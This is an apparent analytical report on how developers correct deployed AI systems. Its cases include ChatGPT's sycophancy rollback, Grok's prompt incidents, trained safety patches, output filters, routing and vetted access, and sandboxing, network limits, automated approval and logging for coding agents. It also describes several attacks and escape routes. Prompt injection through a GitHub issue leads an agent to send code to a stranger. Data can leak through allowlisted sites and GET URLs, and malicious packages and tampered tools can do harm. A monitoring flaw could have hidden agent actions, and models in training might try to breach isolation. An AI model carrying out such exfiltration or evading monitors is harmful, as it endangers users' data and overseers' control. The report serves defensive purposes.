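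OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The longer account of 2 May gives a detailed chronology but no sycophancy score for either version, so outsiders can't tell from it how large the change was or how completely the rollback reversed it. OpenAI promised to let behavioural faults block future launches, to test for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates.

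Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. This comparison can't show whether the prompt or the training was responsible, because OpenAI changed both within a few days. Some of the differences may also have been part of the fix.

### What the GPT-5 update measured

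OpenAI published much more about an update it made in October 2025. On 3 October, it replaced ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5 from 15 August, with one trained to respond better to people in distress. It released scores for both versions on 27 October in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

OpenAI's companion post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), describes the method. Staff defined the types of harm, wrote guides to good and bad replies, and asked outside clinicians to review their definitions. They then trained the model and measured it again. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal replies or rating the model's replies.

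| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, replies without disallowed content | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance, replies without disallowed content | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm intent, replies without disallowed content | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm instructions, replies without disallowed content | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism, replies without disallowed content | 93.3% | 92.5% |
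| Factual questions, accuracy | 46% | 44% |
| Factual questions, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 49% | 52% |

The model improved in 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content and on all four tests of resistance to jailbreaks. It did slightly worse on extremism and made more factual errors. These declines are small enough to be noise, and OpenAI gives no margins of error, but it was right to publish them. A developer would miss such side effects if it tested only the behaviour it had set out to correct.

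The largest gains need some discounting because OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which made the August version likely to score poorly. On the mental health test, the share of bad replies fell by about 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%, but OpenAI estimates that it fell by 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the share fell by about 95% on the test and about 80% in real traffic. These are still big improvements, though OpenAI warns that such conversations are rare and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users it had reported that spring.

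The clinicians' ratings don't isolate the effect of the update either, because the clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, not with the August version. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the October model, but agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The automated scores therefore measure how well replies match OpenAI's guides, and a particular clinician might still disapprove of a reply that scores well.

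The addendum does not measure excessive caution. Its content tests count replies that avoid disallowed material, so a model that answered every sad remark with a crisis line number could score very well. Reviewers of this kind of update should ask for a second set of conversations in which people are sad or angry but in no danger.

OpenAI kept its new tests and, in the GPT-5.1 system card, described them as an expansion of its baseline safety evaluations. The correction therefore also improved the checks on later models.

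### Changing the instructions

A model processes the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of text. The instructions change how likely each reply is, but they can't guarantee that the model will follow them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, says in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word.

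A system prompt usually adds only a little processing to each request, and staff can undo a change by restoring the old wording. But the prompt applies to every conversation in the product, so a sentence written for one topic may affect responses on many others.

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers people on his social network, X. On 14 May 2025 someone changed Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, such as a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The behaviour stopped within hours. The Decoder reported that xAI had restored the previous prompt, and that it had also blamed a February incident on an unauthorised change by one employee.

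xAI's May statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, admitted that the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

Grok's instructions caused a worse incident that July. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to the public prompt that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Late on 7 July, a separate software update began adding old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled it on X after about 16 hours.

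xAI looked for the cause by experimentally removing parts of the instructions. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it blamed three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The last two would look harmless in most prompts, but on a thread full of hate speech they encouraged Grok to join in.

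xAI explained that the fault was separate from the underlying language model. It had a procedure for testing the model together with its prompt before release, but the old instructions arrived through other software. After deleting them, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had produced the bad replies. It said this confirmed the repair but gave no success rate.

xAI also published the new prompt, but Willison pointed out that the line about offending people did not appear in the prompt history it had already published. A public prompt is useful only if it includes everything the software adds. It is also hard to separate the effect of the old instructions from that of the line added over the holiday weekend, which xAI removed on 8 July.

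The New York Times tested Grok's answers under different versions of the prompt. According to The Decoder, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, although Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A developer could run a similar test before changing a prompt, using a fixed set of questions that includes topics the change shouldn't affect.

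Later that month xAI added more instructions for Grok 4. One was to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another, which Willison (2025) describes, was not to trust web sources about its own identity, and was added after the model had given its surname as Hitler. xAI soon added "even when asked" to the second instruction. Each addition dealt with a fault that people had seen, but additions make the prompt longer, and its instructions can interact in ways that a test of the latest fault won't reveal.

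### A trained patch

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, propose a method somewhere between prompting and retraining. A language model first converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Their patch places 50 extra vectors in front of those for the user's text. Training adjusts these extra vectors, which need not correspond to any words, while the model's own weights stay fixed. In Llama-2-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, each vector contains 4,096 numbers, so the patch has about 200,000 numbers, equal to 0.003% of the model's weight count.

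To train a patch, the developer needs a safer model to imitate, but access to its written replies is enough. The patch first learns to reproduce those replies. It then learns from pairs in which $y_w$ is the safer model's reply to a prompt $x$, and $y_l$ is a worse reply from the original model. If $M$ is the original model and $M+P$ the patched one, this stage minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{M+P}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_M(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{M+P}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_M(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

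$\pi$ is the probability that a model assigns to a reply, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, usually 0.1 in these experiments. The result gets smaller as the patch makes the safer reply more likely relative to the worse one, compared with the original model. The researchers used both stages because imitation alone kept the text fluent but did little for safety, while the second stage alone reduced toxic language but made the text worse.

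The researchers patched open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to reduce toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests. The toxicity test uses prompts that tend to draw offensive continuations, and a model fails a prompt if any one of several continuations is toxic. The researchers also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to see whether the toxicity patches had damaged their general knowledge.

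| Model | Failed prompts, unpatched | Failed prompts, patched | MMLU, unpatched | MMLU, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

A plain instruction to generate safe responses did far less, leaving failure rates between 83% and 90%. The table makes the size of the patch's effect look more certain than it is, because other experiments in the paper give failure rates of 12.5% and 43% for toxicity patches on Llama-2. Aya-23 had the lowest toxicity but lost more than five points on MMLU. Its score on computer security fell from 66% to 52%, which a developer would want to know before giving the patch to programmers.

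Training the Llama-2 patch took about 1.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 96 for the safer model it was trained to imitate. The file is 4.71 MB, so a customer can download it in under a second, and removing it restores the original model. The patch added 2.5% overhead when running the model. LoRA, a common technique that adds small trainable components inside a model's layers, added 24% in the same comparison. LoRA reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the patch.

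Patched models complied with none of 320 harmful requests, while unpatched models complied with 68% to 70%. The researchers had made the unpatched models unusually compliant by fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions. They had also trained the patch to imitate refusals, and they reported no test of whether it made models refuse harmless requests. Because every request in the test was harmful, a model that refused everything would also have scored perfectly. The experiment shows that a patch can teach a small model to refuse, but not that it can teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

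Patches also interfere with each other. A toxicity patch for Llama-2 initially failed 43% of the time. When the researchers trained it further against gender bias, the failure rate rose to 58%, even though they mixed some of the old examples into the new training. Adding a second patch behind the first raised the rate to 83%, and averaging two separate patches raised it to 100%. When they added refusal of harmful requests as a third goal, the toxicity failure rate was 85% to 99%, depending on how they combined the patches.

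These results hardly support Arif and colleagues' description of their patches as composable. A product in use for a year will probably need more than one correction, so interference between patches is a serious limitation. The developer would have to retest every earlier fault each time it changed the patch. A reviewer can at least spot a suspicious line in a new system prompt, but would learn nothing useful from reading 50 trained vectors.

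### Filters on requests and replies

A classifier that checks a reply while the model is still writing can stop a harmful one partway through. Typically the classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks the text. A lower threshold stops more harmful replies but also more harmless ones. Staff can change a threshold, or change it back, in minutes, while a new classifier can take days to reach users.

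A classifier's running cost depends on its size and how much text it processes. If a classifier needs 10% as much computing as the main model, running it on all traffic adds 10% to the computing cost. If a smaller classifier needing 1% checks everything first and passes on a tenth of the traffic, the two together add only 2%. However, the larger classifier can't catch harmful content that the smaller one misses.

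False refusals tend to affect particular groups of users. For example, Anthropic's retrained classifier wrongly flagged about a fifth of the advanced biology questions. If such questions made up 1% of a product's traffic, these errors would affect only about 0.2% of all requests, but biologists could encounter them often. A developer should therefore publish both the overall false-refusal rate and the rate for legitimate users who work near the forbidden subject. The first sign of a problem may be that these users repeatedly rephrase their questions or stop using the product.

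A filter also protects only the parts of a product where the developer installs it. This became a problem when people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. On 3 January 2026, after nearly a week of criticism, X's safety team blamed the users and threatened to suspend them, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. In the following days, X limited some image functions to paying subscribers.

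On 14 January X went further and said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that this applied to subscribers too. X also announced location-based blocks on generating such images, according to DW.

Gizmodo noted that the restrictions differed between people who tagged the Grok account in a post and people who opened the Grok tab. It was also unclear whether the restrictions worked. According to Social Media Today, some users without subscriptions had said they could still generate images after the earlier limit. The day after the new announcement, The Washington Times (2026) mentioned multiple reports that the editing block was not yet working.

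X described the block as "technological measures", which gave users no way to judge how often it would fail. A developer could measure a correction like this by trying the same set of forbidden edits before and after the change, through every route and with both kinds of account. It would also need to try some harmless edits, such as changing the background of a holiday photograph, to find out what else the filter blocks.

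### Sending a request to another model

Developers can correct a problem in a product by routing conversations to a different model instead of changing the one that causes it. Alongside its October 2025 training, OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones so that people in distress would get better responses. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead wanted a fallback model that would be less useful to an attacker.

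Staff can add or remove a route quickly if the other model is already running and has enough spare capacity. The company pays for the router and for whichever model answers. But the correction works only when the router detects the problem. If the router caught 80% of sensitive conversations and the safer model gave 65% fewer bad replies, bad replies would fall by 52% overall, assuming the missed conversations are typical. They may not be, because a router is more likely to miss someone who mentions a plan indirectly than someone who states it plainly.

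When a conversation switches to another model, users may notice a different tone or find that the new model is worse at the task they had started. A developer can check for this by comparing complaints and abandoned conversations before and after the switch. The developer should also tell users about the change, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, because they may otherwise blame the wrong model. ChatGPT routes some requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as how much reasoning a question needs, so a change of model there doesn't necessarily mean that the user has done something wrong.

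### One model with two sets of safeguards

A company can also apply different filters to different customers, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. The company approves an account and then runs lighter filters on that account's requests. It doesn't need to train another model, and it can withdraw the privilege by changing the account's permissions.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted researchers models with fewer restrictions for defensive security work, according to Scott's news brief in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*. Defenders need this because a filter can't always distinguish their work from an attack. Someone checking whether a company's server is vulnerable may need to write the same exploit as someone trying to break into it. The vetting therefore has to establish who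 the person is and whether they do defensive work.

This vetting assumes that a person's identity and employer are a reasonable guide to what they will do with the model, that they will keep control of their account, and that their organisation will keep any exploit it produces from getting out. But people may change jobs, lend a colleague their login or have it stolen. Continued monitoring can catch some of these failures, but it is harder than monitoring ordinary customers because a vetted defender's legitimate requests also look suspicious.

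Scott reports that several researchers outside the United States and Europe lost access to a tier called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI called this a technical error and told them to verify themselves again. A defender who loses access during an attack may have to work without the model when it would be most useful. Companies that offer vetted access should have a quick way to correct such errors, especially if customers rely on the model in their emergency procedures.

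X's decision to limit image functions to subscribers was a much weaker control. The company argued that it would help hold abusers accountable. Payment can help identify a person after abuse has occurred, but it doesn't show why they want to edit a photograph. X soon had to block the offending edits for subscribers too.

Two products that share the same weights still need separate safeguard tests, because a jailbreak that fails against one product's filters may work against the other's, or the other product may comply without a jailbreak. The case for releasing the less restricted product also depends heavily on how well the company vets users, which tests of the model don't measure. A reviewer should therefore ask how many applicants the company rejects, how often it rechecks approved users and how quickly it can revoke their access.

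### Older models that stay on sale

Further training produces a corrected snapshot of a model but doesn't change existing ones. Companies often keep older snapshots available because customers have built and tested software around them. Those customers may keep using a model with a known fault, and publishing details of the correction can make that fault easier to exploit.

A developer can measure how serious this is by running its new tests on older models. OpenAI did this for its August 2025 version of GPT-5, using tests created after that version's release. Running the tests on every snapshot still on sale would take little work compared with creating them. The developer could then withdraw the snapshots that performed worst or add protection around them.

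An existing classifier may work with several models, but the developer should test it with each one because models can phrase the same harmful answer differently. In a hosted product, the developer can also route some conversations to a different model, as OpenAI did with sensitive ones.

A downloadable patch might be more practical for customers who run a model on their own computers. Arif and colleagues found that the safer model used for training, called the teacher, could come from a different family. The patched Llama-2 failed on 8.3% of the toxicity prompts when the teacher was Aya-23 and 5.0% when it was Llama-3, compared with 18.3% when it was a safer Llama-2. One good model could therefore help correct many older ones. However, each customer would have to install the patch and could remove it at any time.

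The developer can also keep a product's name and replace the model behind it, as DeepSeek has done with "deepseek-chat". Customers then receive corrections automatically, along with changes they have had no chance to test. A fixed snapshot avoids those surprises but keeps the old faults. A sensible compromise is to offer fixed snapshots with a published end date and a list of known faults, so that customers have both time and reason to switch.

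Some older models have to stay in service because newer ones depend on them. Opus 4.8, for example, is the fallback for Fable 5 and receives the requests that Anthropic considers most suspicious. Anthropic therefore has to keep testing and correcting Opus 4.8 for as long as it serves this role.

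## Limiting tools and internet access

Filters sometimes fail to recognise harmful text and let it through, but removing a tool works without having to recognise anything. If a chatbot has no means of sending email, no jailbreak can make it send one. However, people who used the tool properly lose it too.

Developers both expand and restrict models' access to tools after release. In June 2025 OpenAI let the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, access the internet. In an announcement quoted by Willison, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this access was "off by default" and involved "complex tradeoffs". In February 2026 the company introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that removes internet-connected features.

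### How a tool turns text into action

A model with tools produces only text. The software around it, often called a harness, looks for text in an agreed format, such as the name of a tool followed by a command. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. An agent may go through this loop hundreds of times in one task. If a chatbot wrongly suggests deleting a folder, the user can ignore the advice, but if an agent writes a command to delete it, the harness may run the command before anyone reads it.

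The same weights can therefore be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. The loop also gives the developer a good place to intervene, because ordinary software turns the model's text into commands. That software can block a forbidden command every time, however persuasive the text that led to it.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives customers an example of what can go wrong. A user asks Codex to fix a problem that someone has described on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The description includes a command, supposedly for reproducing the problem, that sends the project's latest change to a stranger's server. Codex runs the command, and the stranger receives the code.

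This theft needed an agent that could read private data, read text from a stranger and send data out. Removing any one of these would have prevented it:

- Without private data, the agent could still have run the command, but there would have been nothing worth stealing.
- Without the stranger's text, nobody could have planted the instruction. The agent could still leak data through its own mistake.
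- Without a way to send data out, the command would have failed. A different instruction could still have made the agent delete or corrupt files.

An agent's exposure also grows with use. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains an instruction that would work on a particular agent. If the agent reads 50 pages a day, it will have read 10,000 after 200 days, and its chance of having read at least one such page is $1-(1-1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%. Better training would lower the rate per page, but a busy agent would still read such a page eventually.

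*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) describes a similar combination in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers: untrusted input, autonomous action, privileged access to the system and the ability to add extensions. OpenClaw works with many models, and users extend it with "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that may come from third parties. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, OpenClaw's own security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, said he would "by no means" give such an agent unfettered access to his business.

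### Which tools exist and what the agent can log in to

A team should start with the list of tools, because a tool that isn't there needs no further controls. Consumer products usually offer the tools and let cautious users opt out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lists what Lockdown Mode limits or turns off:

- live web access and images in responses
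- Deep Research, in which the model searches many sources for a report
- Agent Mode, in which it carries out tasks for the user
- live connections to other services, and network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace
- file downloads.

The setting still allows browsing, but only of copies of pages that OpenAI has stored. Reading a stored copy sends nothing outside OpenAI's network, so an attacker can't extract data by having the model put it in a web address. The setting mainly stops data from leaving, and the model may still read malicious instructions in a stored copy.

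OpenAI intends Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and says most people don't need it. It was first available to organisations, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. Administrators can still allow particular apps, and particular actions within them, for work that depends on them. Each exception can make it possible for data to leak again, so someone should check what data the app can receive.

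Companies can limit the tools in Codex too. *Codex CLI Network Security* (2026), a guide to the command-line version, shows a settings file in which an administrator turns off web search and lists the only outside tool servers that Codex may use. Central settings override the local file, so editing that file won't bypass them.

If a team removes too many tools, users soon complain that the agent can't open a page or find a document. Users don't complain about excess tools, so a team can look for those by comparing the tools an agent has with the ones it used over the past month.

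Credentials are the passwords, keys and login tokens that let an agent into other systems. An agent running on someone's own computer often starts with the same access as that person. It is safer to give the agent its own account with access only to what its task requires. In November 2026 OpenAI listed agent identity among the measures it uses to run persistent agents such as OpenClaw, alongside sandboxing, automated review, monitoring and trusted services that manage the agents.

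A narrower method lets the agent use a credential without seeing it. In the web version of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the credentials for the user's code repository outside the sandbox. A separate program checks where the agent wants to send its changes and then passes the request to GitHub. A misled agent can still propose bad code, but it can't copy the credentials and send them to someone.

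Separate accounts take work to set up, and the agent will fail when a task unexpectedly needs more access. Those failures appear as login or permission errors, but excessive access is harder to notice because everything works. One way to check for it is to ask the agent to open a harmless test file that it should not be able to read. It is also a warning sign if the agent's work is recorded under an employee's name, because nobody can then tell which of them did it.

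### What the sandbox covers

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default limits on commands that Codex runs on a user's computer. These commands can change files in the project folder, except for certain settings and version-control files. They can read most other files that the user can read, but have no network access.

OpenAI chose these limits to keep Codex useful. Commands can read files outside the project folder because compilers and other programming tools need files from all over the computer, and many ordinary jobs would fail without them. This means a command may also be able to read a file containing passwords. With the network off, it can't upload what it reads, but it can't download a missing package either. Of the three conditions for theft, the default leaves access to private data in place and removes the direct way to send that data out.

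Codex applies these restrictions on the user's own computer instead of moving the work to a virtual machine. Many programmers have customised their laptops over years, and OpenAI says recreating that set-up elsewhere can take a lot of work.

Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code also restricts access to both files and the network. The company's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that each restriction is ineffective without the other, because a misled agent with open network access could send out keys it finds on the computer, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

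Claude Code's sandbox covers only the commands it runs through Bash, a standard command-line program. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in file tools, outside tool servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points) still run directly on the computer. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine restricts those too. The sandbox works on macOS and Linux, but Anthropic tells Windows users to run Claude Code inside WSL2, which provides a Linux system within Windows.

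In Anthropic's internal testing, sandboxing reduced requests for the user's permission by 84%. Fewer interruptions are useful, but this figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

A sandbox that is too strict makes programs fail when they try to write temporary files or use a shared library. A team can check whether a sandbox is too loose by having the agent try to create a harmless file outside the project. The agent should try this with every tool, since a built-in file editor may succeed even if a command fails.

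### No network, an allowlist or open access

Network rules determine which other computers an agent can contact. The choice is usually between no access, an allowlist and unrestricted access.

Default internet access differs between coding agents. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup script prepares the project with full internet access, and the agent then works offline unless the customer has turned access on. GitHub limits its Copilot coding agent's access with a firewall and supplies a recommended allowlist. By default, the people in charge of each code repository control the firewall and allowlist settings, but a company can choose to set them for all its repositories. The cloud version of Claude Code has a network access setting for each environment.

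When customers turn on internet access in Codex, they can start with an empty list of allowed sites, use OpenAI's preset list of common software sources, or allow every site. They can also limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the types of web request normally used to retrieve information. This blocks the POST and PUT requests usually used for uploads, but the agent can still leak data by including it in the address of a GET request.

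An allowlist is also only as safe as the sites on it. OpenAI's preset has 71 entries, including GitHub, where anyone can open an account and publish text, so an agent restricted to that list can still read a stranger's instructions. If the agent can also make POST requests, the instructions might include a key to the stranger's account and tell the agent to upload private files there. PromptArmor, which sells security services and so has an interest in finding such weaknesses, says the preset contains several routes for taking data out and that researchers have demonstrated working attacks. Even allowing for that interest, sites that accept public uploads are a good reason for concern.

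A network rule that is too strict can look like a fault in the program. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reported that a connection worked during setup but failed once the agent took over, even though the site was on the allowlist. Another contributor had suggested that programs may need an extra setting to send their requests through Codex's proxy, which checks them. In another thread, *Codex*, a user tested the connection with the network command ping and concluded that there was no access. Ping doesn't use web requests, so it can fail even when internet access is on.

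These errors are a nuisance, and they can lead to a security problem if the user responds by allowing every site. It would be better to find the blocked address in the log and decide whether to add it to the list of allowed sites. To check for a rule that is too loose, the team can have the agent request a harmless page that isn't on the list and confirm that the request fails.

### Approving single actions

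Some actions, such as downloading a file from a new site, need more permission than the sandbox gives. By default, Codex asks the user before taking them. This gives users control, but Anthropic warns that constant requests can lead to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Users may also turn the restrictions off, which Codex allows through its Full Access mode unless their company forbids it.

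OpenAI now offers a middle course in which a second agent decides whether to allow the action. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of its use inside the company:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
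| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

Codex would have interrupted users 720 times under manual approval. With automated review, it interrupted them three times, a 240-fold reduction. OpenAI says the reduction is generally about 200-fold. If each approval took ten seconds, users would have saved nearly two hours in total.

The snapshot is better evidence of convenience than of safety. The reviewer approved 713 actions and denied seven, but the snapshot doesn't show how many of the approved actions a careful person would have refused. If that number were also seven, the reviewer would have missed half of the bad actions, and the table would look the same. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer catches "many" of the actions humans would want stopped and that it did well on separate tests of dangerous actions. By April 2026, it accounted for most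 use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, measured in tokens. This shows that staff are willing to work with it, but they would be just as willing if it approved too much.

Whether automated review makes a product safer depends on what users did before. It adds a check for people who used Full Access, but those who read every request carefully may lose some protection. For most people it is probably an improvement, because few will carefully read 720 requests. A person should still approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as making a payment or publishing private material.

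If approval is too strict, users answer within a second or switch to a less restricted mode. A reviewer that hasn't refused anything in thousands of actions may be too permissive, or the agent may have behaved well. The team can check by adding test actions that the reviewer should refuse.

### Keeping a log and stopping the agent

A log should record what the agent tried to do, what it did, and who or what approved it. OpenAI tells Codex users to always review the agent's work log along with its results. The company also offers logs for business versions of ChatGPT that show which apps people use and what data they share. Logging hardly reduces an agent's usefulness, but it requires storage and staff time and creates another collection of private data to protect.

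An incomplete log may look normal, so the team can check it against records that the agent can't alter, such as those of the network firewall. If the firewall recorded a connection that isn't in the agent's log, the log is incomplete. Well-funded companies can have gaps in monitoring too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

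In most products the user can end a session with a stop button. That may not be enough for an agent that runs for days, because it may have started programs on other machines or scheduled work for later. The team also needs to cancel those jobs and withdraw the agent's credentials, using controls that the agent can't change. Stopping can also do damage, since an agent interrupted halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable. The only good way to learn whether a stop control works is to try it on a harmless task and then look for anything still running.

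OpenAI automatically ends a training job if its monitoring detects that the job has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A released agent meant to browse the web would need a different trigger, such as a connection to a forbidden site.

A team should also plan how it will restore access. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then considered each type of work separately. A company with a released product could do much the same, first restoring the tools its customers need most and leaving the riskiest ones off.

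### A coding agent that needs a package

Suppose a small company asks a coding agent to make its online shop produce PDF invoices. The agent needs a package, a piece of reusable software, that isn't installed. Programmers normally download packages from registries such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The project folder contains the password to a customer database.

| Network setting | What the agent can do | What it can't do | Main harms that remain |
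|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Edit and test code with packages already installed | Install a new package or call an outside service | Bad or malicious changes to the code |
| **Registries only, with GET requests** | Also download and update packages | Read documentation elsewhere or test a connection to a payment service | Malicious packages, as well as bad changes |
| **Open access** | Also read any website and use any online service | Nothing, as far as the network is concerned | Also theft of code, passwords and customer data, or attacks on other systems |

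An agent without network access can still use packages installed beforehand. In Codex, the company can install the PDF package through the setup script, which has internet access, and then let the agent work offline. This suits a task whose requirements are known in advance. If the agent finds halfway through that it needs another package, someone has to add it to the script and start again.

The setup script is also a risk because some packages run code while they are being installed, and during setup that code has full internet access. A malicious package could send out any password it found before the agent started. If the same package were installed later, under a registry allowlist, it would have far fewer places to send the password. The company should keep the database password out of the environment and specify exact versions of packages that someone has checked.

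A registry allowlist suits an agent that has to try several packages, but the agent can still download a harmful package from an approved registry. For example, the model may slightly misremember a package's name, and an attacker may have published something harmful under the wrong name. Limiting the agent to GET requests prevents it from publishing the company's code to the registry but doesn't prevent harmful downloads.

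The attack in OpenAI's GitHub example would work as written only with open access. With no network, or with registries only, the agent couldn't fetch the description of the problem. If a user pasted it in, the command would still fail because it couldn't reach the stranger's server. Under OpenAI's broader preset, the agent could read the description on GitHub, but the command would fail because the server isn't on the preset's list. An attacker who knew the list could choose a site that was on it.

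An offline agent can still do damage that appears later. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a package that tidies code. An agent could insert malicious code into the project's installed copy, and the usual list of changed files might not show it. If the programmer's editor runs Prettier on every save, the malicious code will then run outside the sandbox, possibly with internet access. Reinstalling packages from a trusted source before using the agent's work would remove this change.

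For the invoice task, the company should probably choose the package itself, install it during setup and keep the agent offline. If the agent needs to compare packages, temporary access to one registry is reasonable. Open access is hard to justify just for reading documentation, because a separate agent without the company's code or passwords could read it and take notes. Those notes would still contain text written by strangers, so the coding agent should not treat them as instructions.

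### Why OpenAI trains offline but sells online agents

OpenAI is stricter with models in training than with the products it sells. On 23 October 2026 it announced that it would train its most advanced ("frontier") models without live internet access. The models still use browsers and coding tools, but in what OpenAI calls an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Agents can communicate only with other agents OpenAI has authorised. The company says training and most evaluation don't require live access.

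OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. OpenAI also runs some tests with the usual safeguards off, as it did before the Hugging Face break-in. It therefore relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training than after release.

In a released product, network limits mainly guard against strangers misleading an otherwise helpful model, but in training, OpenAI has to assume that the model itself may try to get out. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) quotes the company as wanting the boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". OpenAI's tests have found weaknesses in this isolation, so the company doesn't rely on it alone.

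Live internet access is also more useful to customers than it is in training. A model can learn to use a browser from stored pages, but a customer who wants to book a train needs the live timetable. The offline rule required OpenAI to build a substitute for the web, and after July the company at first kept some connections for measuring performance, keeping logs and checking logins, according to Business Standard. Complete physical separation would be more burdensome. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said it would require research teams at data centres around the world and doubted that the extra security would justify this.

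The case for treating released agents differently from agents in training is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how well training and release tests have worked. Released agents also have things that agents in training lack, such as customers' passwords and private files. OpenAI labels some network features "Elevated Risk", and says in *Elevated Risk labels* that existing protections across the industry don't yet fully address the risks, especially prompt injection. It lets customers decide whether to accept those risks. A customer can reasonably do so for his own data, but not on behalf of a company whose website his agent might damage.

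Because offline training uses stored pages, later stages still need to test how a model handles pages that change in response to its actions and attackers who adjust their methods to see what works. The model will first encounter these when OpenAI's employees or customers connect it to the live web, which is a good reason to begin with a short allowlist and extend it gradually, even if the model did well offline.

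## Justifying and approving a change when the base model is the same

Before extending an allowlist, retraining a model's tone or tightening a filter, a developer has to decide how much of the original release testing to repeat. Repeating all of it would take too long for an urgent repair and be impractical for a company that updates its products often. OpenAI gives frequent releases as a reason for using quick automated capability tests, with occasional deeper studies to check them. Developers also avoid repeating tests by arguing that the earlier assessment still covers the changed system. They may say that the model is no more capable than before, that the change only adds protection, or that they can limit and undo any harm.

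### A model that is no more capable

The argument from capability goes like this:

1. At release, the developer measured the most that the model could do in areas where it might cause serious harm.
2. The change has not materially raised that maximum.
3. The protections that the developer judged sufficient for that level of capability are still in place.
4. The original decision therefore still holds.

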